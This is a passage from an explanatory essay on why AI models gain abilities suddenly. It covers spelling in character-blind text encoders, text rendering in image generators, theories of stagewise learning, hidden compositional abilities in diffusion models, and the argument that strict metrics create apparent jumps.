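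T5 also did worse on common words than on rare ones, although language models usually do better on what they have seen most. This is probably because the common words are single chunks. Liu and colleagues checked this by training all of T5, including the encoder, on the spelling examples. The largest version improved from 65% to 90% on the rarest words but only from 66% to 68% on the most common. The model can learn to spell the pieces of a rare word from other words in the examples, but a test word that is a single chunk never appears there because the examples don't include the test words.

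### The "spelling miracle"

A character-blind model can still learn to spell if it is large enough. Liu and colleagues gave Google's language model PaLM 20 examples of the task and then the same test words. With 8 billion parameters, PaLM spelled 62–84% of the words correctly, depending on the frequency group. With 62 billion it spelled 97–99% correctly, and with 540 billion, 99–100%. The researchers call this the "spelling miracle" because PaLM had to infer the letters of each chunk from how people use it in text.

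They say the miracle requires more than 100 billion parameters, but that is true only by a very strict standard, since the 62-billion-parameter model already spelled English almost perfectly. PaLM did less well in other languages. Even its largest version spelled only 63% of Thai words and 89% of Arabic words correctly, while every size of ByT5 got at least 99% right in both languages. PaLM and T5 were tested differently, so their scores don't form a single curve.

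Much smaller models learn some spelling too. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabulary. To find the source of this knowledge, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small GPT-style model on web text, then trained a probe to judge whether a given chunk contains a given letter. The probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

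Sato and Sasano then repeated the training on altered text. In one version, they replaced every chunk with its own fixed random string. This preserved grammar and meaning but broke their connection with spelling, and the probe's accuracy fell to 53.8%. A model can evidently guess many letters from a word's meaning and grammatical role. For example, a past-tense verb probably ends in *-ed*.

In another version, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter at random, which should have left nothing to learn, but accuracy was still 58.2%. The remaining clue came from the tokenizer. If it always merges *b* and *c* when they are adjacent, a chunk ending in *b* will seldom come just before a chunk starting with *c*, so a chunk's neighbours give a little information about its letters. With a tokenizer built for the purpose, the probe scored 62.4% on randomised text, and 50.1% once they scrambled the chunks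 as well.

Liu and colleagues suggest further sources of spelling clues, such as pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists and typing errors. All of these clues are indirect and many are weak, which may be why a character-blind model has to be large before it can spell reliably.

### Swapping the encoder in an image generator

For the image experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two generators with T5 encoders, two with ByT5 encoders and one with both. All five had the same design and were trained on the same captioned images for 500,000 steps. The encoders stayed frozen during training. The pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, but a word on a sign was legible at that size.

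In the DrawText Spelling test, image generators had to draw a sign with a particular word on it. Each generator drew four images for each of 500 words, 100 from each WikiSpell frequency group. Text-recognition software read the signs, and a word counted as correct only if every letter was right, ignoring capitalization.

The character-aware generators beat the T5 ones by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and at least 30 on the rarest. Encoder size can't explain this, because the smaller ByT5 encoder had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 4.6 billion for the larger T5 encoder. The character-aware generators also beat a version of Imagen trained for more than six times as long, by at least 15 points on common words and 30 on rare ones. The best scores were 94% on common words and 83% on rare ones.

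The true gap between the encoders may be even wider. A hand check of 128 images found that the software never accepted a misspelled word but sometimes rejected a correct one. Of the words it marked as misspelled, 34% from the larger ByT5 generator were actually correct, compared with 9% from the larger T5 generator.

The T5 generators could also have learned spelling from their training images. Liu and colleagues found that around 60% of a random sample of 100 contained writing that corresponded to the caption. Half a million training steps on such examples did not make up for the encoder's limits. They point out that a generator learning from images has to learn each chunk separately, and can do so only if the chunk appears both in a caption and in the matching picture.

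### Words the T5 generators always misspelled

The T5 generators misspelled some words, including "refers", "similarly" and "stomach", in all four images they drew of each. This happened with at least 10% of the most common words, while the ByT5 generators spelled every common word correctly in at least one image.

If errors were spread evenly, this would be rare. Suppose a generator spells 65% of its signs correctly and finds every word equally hard. The chance that all four images of a word are wrong is then

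$$0.35^4 \approx 1.5\%$$

The actual rate was several times higher, so the errors were concentrated in particular words, presumably those whose letters the encoder didn't know. Generating more images and picking the best, as Yu and colleagues did with 16 images per prompt for Parti, doesn't help with such words.

The types of error also suggest that the encoder is responsible. Only the T5 generators swapped word endings, added extra letters or wrote plausible-sounding misspellings such as "accomidate". On 23 common irregular verbs, they added a regular ending in 11% of images, for example writing "fighted" for "fought", while the character-aware generators never made this mistake. This is what one would expect if the T5 generators were partly guessing the letters from meaning and grammar, as in Sato and Sasano's experiment.

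However, all the generators sometimes dropped, repeated, merged or deformed letters. Liu and colleagues call these layout errors and attribute them to the image part of the model, which has to shape and place each letter. A better encoder therefore removed only one cause of bad lettering. Every model also struggled with longer texts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to letters, because ByT5 also differs from T5 in being trained on over 100 languages and on longer stretches of text. Training on many languages usually makes a model worse at English, though, so it is unlikely to explain the better spelling. Liu and colleagues also tested only frozen encoders, and they note that the result may not extend to generators like Parti, whose encoder is trained together with the image part. The experiment makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that Parti's lettering improved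 because its encoder grew.

### The cost to prompt-following and the hybrid encoder

The pure ByT5 generators spelled better than the T5 generator but matched general prompts less well. On 200 general prompts, most of which didn't ask for text, human raters found the images about equally good but judged that the T5 generator matched the prompt better on 60% of prompts. The ByT5 generators were more likely to leave out an object or to give something its usual colour instead of the requested one.

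Reading bytes may not be the cause. ByT5 was trained on about 70 times less English than T5, and Liu and colleagues had not adjusted a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

The fifth generator avoided the problem by using the outputs of both the large T5 encoder and the smallest ByT5, which increased the total size of the encoder by only 4.8%. The difference in prompt-following shrank to within the margin of error, and the spelling gains remained. On 175 more creative prompts written with a graphic designer, raters also preferred this hybrid to the T5 generator for text accuracy, image quality and match to the prompt.

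A later comparison of encoders suggests that a generator needs more than access to letters to spell well. *Glyph-ByT5* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) added different encoders to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and tested it on prompts for posters, cards and similar designs. The table shows the share of words SDXL wrote correctly with each encoder.

| Text encoders | Up to 20 characters | 100 characters or more |
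|---|---|---|
| SDXL's own | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| With T5 added | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| With ByT5 added | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| With Glyph-ByT5 added | 92.6% | 83.2% |

The ByT5 encoder was smaller than the T5 one but scored 12 points higher on short texts and 16 points higher on long ones. Glyph-ByT5 is the same small ByT5 after extra training to match pieces of text with pictures of them in many fonts and to distinguish the correct text from near misses such as "Hdppy" for "Happy". This training raised the scores by another 32 and 41 points. Teaching the encoder what letters look like therefore helped more than giving it individual letters as input, at least on the kind of design the system was built for.

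### What a threshold in size can mean

The smallest ByT5, with 300 million parameters, correctly spelled at least 95% of words in every group shown above. PaLM reached that level somewhere between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and its 62-billion-parameter version is about 200 times the size of the small ByT5. Character-blind models like PaLM needed the extra scale to make up for a missing input, which a small design change could supply. A forecaster who had tested only such models might have wrongly concluded that reliable spelling requires tens of billions of parameters.

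A missing incentive had a similar effect on ramp use in hide-and-seek. In both cases, the curve was flat and then rose, but this does not show how hard the skill itself is.

Increasing model size was also enough to produce spelling. PaLM learned to spell without being given the letters in each word, and Parti's largest version spelled some signs correctly with a character-blind encoder. A developer who kept scaling up the existing designs would have seen spelling improve sharply, and would have needed to predict that improvement. The encoder experiments help explain why the improvement came so late in those designs, but it was still abrupt.

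Missing information about letters also doesn't explain every failure of this kind. *CharBench* (2025) tested language models on counting letters in a word and finding the letter at a given position. How the tokenizer divided the word explained little of the models' performance, which was more closely related to other properties. Large models' knowledge of letters could also be patchy. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples of leading chatbots that, in November 2025, could count the *r*s in "strawberry" but failed when the question changed slightly.

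### Text in images from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Parti, and the open model Stable Diffusion all appeared in 2022. DALL-E 2's developers said it struggled to produce coherent text, and Stable Diffusion's developers listed illegible text as a known limitation. DALL-E 3, which followed in 2023, wrote 23% of the words correctly in short texts and 16% in long ones on the Glyph-ByT5 benchmark.

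Developers now mostly use two harder tests. CVTG-2K measures the share of words a model gets right in scenes, such as posters and street views, that contain two to five separate pieces of text. LongText-Bench tests longer passages. The table combines results from three 2026 reports: *HiDream-O1-Image* by the company HiDream.ai, *LLaDA-Image* by Chen, Chen and colleagues, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*. Where it gives two parameter counts, the first is for the text encoder and the second for the image part.

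| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | CVTG-2K | LongText-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2024 | 4.8 + 12 | 49.7% | 60.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 2025 | 7 | – | 1.9% |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | Undisclosed | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 7 + 20 | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT Image 2 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 78.8% | 98.0% |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 2026 | 8 | 91.3% | 97.9% |
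| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | 2026 | Over 200 | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 2026 | 8 | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| LLaDA-Image | 2026 | 6 | 87.5% | 92.3% |

A model's size is now a poor guide to how well it spells. LLaDA-Image has 6 billion parameters, not counting the separate language module that reads the prompt, and gets 87.5% of words right on CVTG-2K. Janus-Pro-7B scores 1.9% on LongText-Bench, while X-Omni, another 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, scores 90.0%. Janus-Pro beat FLUX.1 by 80% to 66% on a test of drawing the right objects, colours and positions, so it was not a weak generator in general. HiDream's largest model has at least 25 times as many parameters as its smaller one, but scores less than one point higher on either text test.

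HiDream's developers credit HiDream-O1-Image's high scores to its overall design. It uses one network to handle the text and the raw pixels together, while older systems pass the prompt through a separate text encoder and draw a compressed version of the image. But the developers also added slides, posters and documents to the training data, and used reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate text. Comparisons between finished models can't separate the effects of these changes.

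HiDream-O1-Image still receives its prompts as chunks. The 8-billion-parameter version started as Qwen3-VL, a language model that can also interpret images, and kept its vocabulary. Its near-perfect LongText-Bench score therefore shows that an image generator can spell well without a character-aware encoder. Some researchers have continued with character-aware designs. *TextPixs* (2025), for example, describes a two-stream encoder that reduced the share of wrong characters from 21% for the best earlier system to 8%.

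Other developers credit the training data or the text encoder, which reads the prompt. Chen and colleagues used more text-heavy images in a late stage of LLaDA-Image's training to improve its lettering. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another open model, compares the text encoder to a sensor, because later parts of the system can't recover what it fails to pick up. Its developers enlarged only the frozen encoder and saw steady improvement on general prompts, but they didn't report results for spelling. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the sizes of GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.0, or much about how they work. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, which covers these model families and Qwen-Image, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent progress to careful data selection, better captions and additional training on human preferences, as well as scale.

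Scores can also rise without any change to the generator. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter image model gets 84.1% on CVTG-2K by itself and 92.5% when OpenAI's GPT-6 plans the image and the system chooses among several attempts.

The two tests rank the leading models differently. Nano Banana 2.0 beats GPT Image 2 by two points on LongText-Bench but loses to it by 11 on CVTG-2K. The number of texts in the picture doesn't seem to explain Nano Banana's lower score on CVTG-2K, because its accuracy there is 75% with two pieces of text and 80% with five. FLUX.1 does worse with more text, falling from 61% to 43%.

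LongText-Bench no longer separates the best models well. *Boogu-Image-0.1* notes that most leading models average between 96% and 99%, and that the test checks whether the characters are right but not whether the lettering looks natural. Two versions of Boogu's own model have the same average score, although one produces visible flaws in dense text. GPT Image 2 is only in the middle of the LongText-Bench ranking, but it came first in human preference among the six recent models the paper compared.

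Automatic grading can also make lettering seem more accurate than it is. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *WeGenBench* that AI models used to grade images often accept misspelled text as correct, so their benchmark combines such a model with text-recognition software.

No single test covers the whole period, so nobody can say exactly how suddenly image models learned to spell. On CVTG-2K, the best 2024 model in these reports, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, got 65.5% of words right. Emu3.5, with 32 billion parameters, reached 91.2% in 2025, and SenseNova-U1.5 reached 94.8% in 2026. Most of the measured improvement came between 2024 and 2025, but one best score per year can't show whether it came in a single release or in many small steps.

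## Small controlled experiments and theory: why learning can proceed in steps

Image generators were slow to learn spelling because they lacked an input, and hide-and-seek agents were slow to use ramps because they had no incentive to at first. Learning can also stall and then improve suddenly when a network has all the information it needs and an incentive to improve from the start. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this and tested them on tasks small enough to measure in detail.

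Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a general explanation for reinforcement learning. They build on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its parameters. The extended theory predicts that an agent will first adopt a simple policy that performs badly, then switch quite suddenly to a more complex one that performs better. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.)

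### The trade-off between regret and complexity

The theory assigns two numbers to each policy. Regret, *G*, is the gap between its average reward and that of the best possible policy. The local learning coefficient, *λ*, measures complexity, meaning how finely tuned the network's parameters must be to produce the policy. The nearby parameter settings whose regret is within a small tolerance of the policy's own form a region, and halving the tolerance shrinks the region's volume by a factor of about 2<sup>*λ*</sup>. This factor is 32 if *λ* is 5 and about 33,000 if *λ* is 15.

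The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Instead of adjusting a single network, it gives a weight to every possible setting of the parameters and revises all the weights as it sees more games. After *n* games, the total weight near a policy is roughly proportional to *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>, where

$$F = nG + \lambda\log n$$

The learner therefore favours the policy with the lowest *F*. Since log *n* grows much more slowly than *n*, complexity matters most at first and regret matters most in the end. A simple policy 1 and a better but more complex policy 2 are tied when

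$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}$$

Suppose the simple policy has a regret of 0.15 and a coefficient of 5, and the complex one has a regret of 0.05 and a coefficient of 15. The right-hand side is then 10/0.1 = 100, and the two policies tie at about 647 games.

| Games, *n* | *F* of simple policy | *F* of complex policy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.0 | 74.1 | Over a trillion to 1 for the simple policy |
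| 600 | 122.0 | 126.0 | 53 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 647 | 129.4 | 129.4 | Even |
| 700 | 137.8 | 133.3 | 89 to 1 for the complex policy |
| 1,000 | 184.5 | 153.6 | Over a trillion to 1 for the complex policy |

Between 600 and 700 games, the learner's experience grows by only a sixth, but the regret of its favoured policy falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The regret falls because the learner switches from one policy to the other, while neither policy improves. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and Elliott and colleagues note that the learner's initial weights can delay or prevent such a switch.

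### Three phases in a gridworld

To test the theory, Elliott and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random cell in the rest. Each extra move reduced the reward by 2%. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. They estimated the coefficient by sampling parameter settings close to the trained ones.

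The table gives the average coefficient in each phase, across 25 runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and fell sharply between phases, while the coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose sharply at the same points. The rise in complexity provides the stronger test, because researchers had already seen plateaus and sudden drops in reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues cite the AlphaZero study as an example.

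The three phases depend on the set-up. For the 25 runs, Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that made two transitions most likely. When the reward shrank by only 1% per move, some mixtures of games never produced the second phase, and the mouse went straight from the first to the third. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, the corner has no special value, and neither of the first two phases appears. The steps therefore occur in a task where a simple policy can do tolerably well by taking a shortcut.

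A larger gap lies between the Bayesian learner and actual training. The Bayesian learner compares all policies at once and can move its weight from one to another, however far apart their parameters are. Actual training changes one network in small steps that depend on the slope at its current position. It could stay on a plateau because the slope there is almost zero, even after the better policy has the lower *F*. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two processes is an open problem. Their proof also requires that no game can earn more than the best policy would from the same starting position, which holds when actions have fixed results but can fail when luck is involved. The environment in the theory is also fixed, whereas in self-play an agent's opponents change as it learns.

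### Plateaus in gradient training

Another line of theory studies gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how a network whose parameters start near zero can pass through a series of saddle points, where the slope is zero but at least one direction still leads downhill. Training slows near each saddle point and speeds up after it, so the error alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. Mathematicians have proved this for some simple networks, but not for the whole training of deep ones.

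*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for the study of simple layered models, shows how this can produce a sudden ability. In these models, the strength of a skill is the product of parameters in successive layers. If both are tiny, changing either has little effect, so both change slowly. In the simplest case, the strength *x* grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,x(1-x)$$

where *r* is larger for skills that come up more often. This gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose *r* is 1. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength takes 6.9 units of time to reach half strength, and one that starts at a millionth takes 13.8. In both cases, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units. A weaker start lengthens the wait but leaves the climb unchanged.

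The skill grows quickly during the climb, but it was already growing during the plateau, at an almost constant percentage rate. A sensitive enough measurement inside the network could therefore give warning of the climb.

### Combining shape, colour and size

Image generators offer another way to study steps, because a picture can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on 5,000 images of single objects. Each object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images showed only four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one feature. The models received each request as three numbers instead of text, so a poor text encoder couldn't cause their mistakes.

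The hardest test was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training object in at least two features. Okawa and colleagues used three probes to judge each generated object's shape, colour and size, and multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch (a pass through the training data), but it drew too many objects in red, the colour of most training examples. It learned to make the easier new combinations blue around epoch 20, and the small triangle blue around epoch 40. The score for the small blue triangle then rose suddenly.

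Multiplying probabilities can turn uneven progress into a jump. With probabilities of 0.9 for shape, 0.9 for size and 0.1 for colour, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. If the probability for colour rises to 0.9, the product rises ninefold to 0.73, while the average rises by less than half, to 0.9.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that this multiplication partly explains sudden abilities in large models, but it probably explains little of the final jump in their own experiment. Once the shape and size scores are nearly perfect, the product almost equals the colour score, and the model didn't become good at changing colour until late in training. The jump therefore mostly reflects a late improvement in one skill. Averaging the three scores makes progress look smoother because it dilutes that improvement with two skills the model already had.

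They also give a simple formula for tasks that need several skills. If the model has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill at each step, never forgets one and learns them independently, the chance that it has all *n* skills after *t* steps is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

The table shows roughly how many steps it takes to reach three levels when *p* is 5%.

| Skills needed | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
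|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 3 | 12 | 31 | 66 |
| 10 | 31 | 53 | 89 |

Needing more skills mainly lengthens the flat period at the start. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 58 steps with ten skills and 43 with one. The ten-skill climb still looks much steeper on a logarithmic axis, because it covers less than a threefold increase in training, compared with a 22-fold increase for one skill. These figures are averages over many imagined runs. In any single run, the combined ability appears all at once, when the model acquires the last skill.

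Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Such models can suggest hypotheses about larger systems but not confirm them. Their check on photographs of faces only partly matched the main result. The model generally learned the harder combinations later, but it learned one unseen combination before the training examples. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

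### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A model may also be able to draw something before it responds correctly to a request for it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At many checkpoints, they compared ordinary requests with two other methods. In the first, they added or subtracted the pattern for a concept, such as blue, in the network's activations. In the second, they asked for a stronger blue than any in the training images.

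Both methods began to work at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. With ordinary requests, some runs succeeded from about 8,000 steps and others never did.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learned to change colour and size separately, and later learned to connect ordinary requests to that ability. To test this, they took the part of the network that processes requests from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, ordinary requests worked from about the same point in training as the other two methods.

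In this experiment, the first stage looks like a real and sudden change inside the model, since different methods began to work at about the same time. The jump at 8,000 steps mainly marks when an existing ability became accessible. The evidence is weaker for the first stage than for the second, because another method might have worked before 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking, where other researchers have found gradual progress inside the network before the visible jump. The order of events also differs from that in the Hex experiments, where the agent's play improved before probes could detect the relevant concepts in its network.

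The delay can last throughout training. In a test with photographs of faces, the model never learned to draw women with hats in response to ordinary requests during two million training steps, although changing its activations produced such images from about step 500,000.

*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) gives further evidence of hidden combinations. Its method extracts concepts from a trained diffusion model and combines them during image generation, without retraining the model.

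### Later tests with other models and more objects

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of these experiments. In the model, a network first learns the concepts that make the largest difference to its output or vary most in the training data. The model also predicts that the network's output for a new combination can start moving towards the right answer, turn towards the most similar training example and later come back. Yang and colleagues then observed this reversal in a diffusion model. Someone who tested only two checkpoints could therefore see an ability appear, disappear or stay the same, depending on which two they chose.

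How suddenly combinations appear also depends on how the model represents images. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) repeated the shapes experiment with two image tokenizers. Progress was gradual with a tokenizer that used continuous values and more abrupt with one that used a fixed set of tokens, though the model ended up about equally good with both. Since the data and the requested combinations were the same, the abruptness can't come from the task alone.

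Farid and colleagues found a more lasting difference when they changed what the model had to predict. Models that predicted continuous values learned to draw new combinations, while MaskGIT, which chooses among fixed tokens, was much worse at this. Parti also chooses among fixed tokens, but it is far larger and was trained on far more varied images, so this result does little to explain why Parti's lettering improved.

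Okawa's and Park's experiments both used pictures of single objects. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied scenes with several objects in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* In one test, a sphere and a cube could each be any of ten colours, giving 100 colour pairs. The researchers left up to 80 pairs out of training but still showed the model every colour on each object. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as more pairs were left out. The same happened in similar tests that combined colour with the number or position of objects, and position was hardest. Learning each concept separately was therefore not enough for the model to combine them reliably, contrary to what the simple formula assumes.

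Counting was particularly erratic. Models trained on 2,000 images drew the right number of objects almost every time, largely because they had memorised the images. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn counting from, and recovered with 100,000. During training on 10,000 or 50,000 images, one type of model got better at counting and then worse, but its training loss fell smoothly throughout and showed neither change.

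Some theories predict a regular series of steps. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, used an artificial grammar in which symbols expand into strings of smaller symbols, level by level. If each symbol has *m* possible expansions, the number of examples needed to learn the rules at level *ℓ* is proportional to

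$$m^{\ell+1}$$

With eight expansions per symbol, each level takes eight times as many examples as the one below. The steps are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so someone who had seen the first few could predict the next. Favero and colleagues' experiments matched this pattern. In models trained on ordinary text and photographs, they found that the output became coherent over longer distances as training continued. Many small steps like these could add up to smooth overall progress.

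*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) connected the ability to combine concepts to a specific feature of the network. In the models that could draw more objects than any training image contained, each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few parts of the request. Models that couldn't do this lacked that property, and enforcing it made a previously failing model succeed. This is good evidence of a real difference inside the models, but it doesn't show whether the property develops suddenly.

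### Changes inside the model and changes in what is visible

The theories differ on what happens inside a model when its score jumps. The theory of a trade-off between regret and complexity predicts a real change, in which a new policy takes over. The theory of S-shaped growth also predicts a real change, but one that begins long before it shows in the model's behaviour. Multiplying scores can produce a jump even if every skill improves gradually. If a model is slow to connect requests to an ability it already has, its score jumps after the main internal change is over.

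Whether researchers can predict a sudden success depends on its cause. If it comes from combining skills that improve gradually, they can track each skill separately and predict when the combination will work. If ordinary requests don't reveal an ability the model already has, they can look for it by changing the model's activations or exaggerating the requests. Neither method would necessarily predict a switch between policies, because practicing the old policy need not bring the agent closer to the new one.

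### BAGEL: understanding, drawing and editing images

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar sequence at a much larger scale. Its model, BAGEL, interprets, draws and edits images, and was trained on about five trillion tokens of text, images and video. The developers tested saved checkpoints and recorded how much training BAGEL needed to reach 85% of its best score on each ability.

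| Ability | Tokens needed (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 |
| Drawing from a description | 0.68 |
| Ordinary editing | 2.64 |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 |

Like the phases of hide-and-seek, these figures show when each ability matured but not how suddenly. The developers' definition of an emerging ability, like Wei and colleagues', also covers gradual improvement. For example, BAGEL learned to spell "hello" and its own name in pictures somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion tokens, a range that covers most of the training run.

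Editing that requires reasoning gives better evidence of a rapid change. On a test of such editing, BAGEL scored about 15 out of 100 at three trillion tokens and eventually reached 45. If 45 was its best score, it reached 85% of its best, about 38, after only a fifth more training. The test gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the rise. In the developers' examples from before 3.5 trillion tokens, BAGEL tended to return the original picture almost unchanged, while later checkpoints made sensible edits. The improvement wasn't clearly visible in its training loss.

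Editing depends on both understanding and drawing, but multiplying those two abilities together doesn't explain why editing improved so late. Both had reached at least 85% of their best scores by 0.68 trillion tokens, so their product was already at least 72% of its best possible value. Editing with reasoning was still at a third of its final score at three trillion tokens, so it must have needed something else.

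A change in the training data may have contributed to the rapid improvement in editing. Partway through training, the developers increased the resolution of the images and raised the share of material that interleaves text with several images or video frames from 25% to 45%. Such material shows how one picture changes into another, which is close to what editing requires. The change came at about 2.5 trillion tokens according to the training recipe, but at three trillion, just before the rapid improvement, according to the discussion of the results. The same model trained on an unchanged mixture might have improved more gradually.

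BAGEL could also do more than ordinary requests revealed. When the finished model wrote out its reasoning before editing a picture, its score rose from 44.9 to 55.3. The developers tested the earlier checkpoints without this step, so BAGEL may have been able to make some of these edits before its scores began to climb.

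## Re-measurement: which jumps disappear under another metric

BAGEL's editing score rose rapidly even though the test gives partial credit. Many other tests give none, such as those scored by exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if every part is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such strict measures can make smooth improvement look like a jump.

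### How a strict measure creates a jump

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Larger models usually predict the next token better, and the improvement is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a model of *N* parameters that gets a single token right with probability

$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. If an answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, and the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). As *p* rises, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. For long answers, the chance of a perfect one stays near zero until *p* is high, then climbs steeply.

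Schaeffer and colleagues compared two metrics on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly.

Small tests can add to the effect. A model that gets one question in 1,000 right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

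"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures. One was whether the model's output exactly matched the target answer, and the other was whether the model gave the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability.

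### Jumps made on purpose in vision networks

If a metric alone can cause a jump, researchers should be able to produce one in a network that improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with three kinds of image-processing network. They chose images because they knew of no abrupt changes in vision models' abilities. The image generator Parti had shown it could draw lettering the year before, but nobody had measured how suddenly that ability appeared.

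The first networks were autoencoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then try to rebuild it. Schaeffer and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the middle layer got wider. The researchers then invented a stricter score, the share of the *N* test images with an error below a cutoff *c*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\lVert x_n-\hat{x}_n\rVert^2 < c\right]$$

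Here $x_n$ is an image, $\hat{x}_n$ is the network's copy, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With cutoffs such as 0.003 and 0.004, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size. At a cutoff of 0.004, an image whose error falls from 0.0041 to 0.0039 changes from a failure to a success, while an image whose error falls much further, from 0.02 to 0.005, still counts as a failure.

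The second experiment used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to identify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. Schaeffer and colleagues then gave credit only when the network identified every character in a short series, and the ability appeared to emerge abruptly.

The third used LeNet, an early neural network for recognising handwritten digits. Its accuracy followed an ordinary S-shaped curve as the network grew. The researchers again required several correct answers in a row, up to ten. If accuracy on one digit rises from 70% to 90% to 98%, the chance of getting ten right rises from 3% to 35% to 82%. The jump looked even sharper when they plotted only a few network sizes.

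These experiments show that the choice of measure alone can produce a jump. Because Schaeffer and colleagues picked the measures to produce that effect, the experiments can't establish how often it explains published jumps. The researchers also state that language models may still have genuinely emergent abilities.

### The letters of "Welcome Friends"

The phrase on the kangaroo's sign in Parti's test, "Welcome Friends", has 14 letters. If a model gets each letter right with probability *p* and errors are independent, it spells the whole phrase correctly with probability *p*<sup>14</sup>. The second column of the table shows this probability.

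| Letters right | Phrases right if errors are independent | Phrases right if errors are concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 21% |
| 90% | 23% | 61% |
| 95% | 49% | 80% |
| 99% | 87% | 96% |

Raising the share of correct letters from 80% to 95% makes a perfect phrase 11 times as likely. Parti's lettering could therefore have improved gradually as the model grew, while the share of perfect signs rose sharply.

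Independence is a reasonable assumption for LeNet, because the researchers can draw the ten digits at random, but a poor one for the letters of a word. Liu and colleagues found that character-blind generators misspelled at least 10% of common words in all four images, so some words were much harder for them than others.

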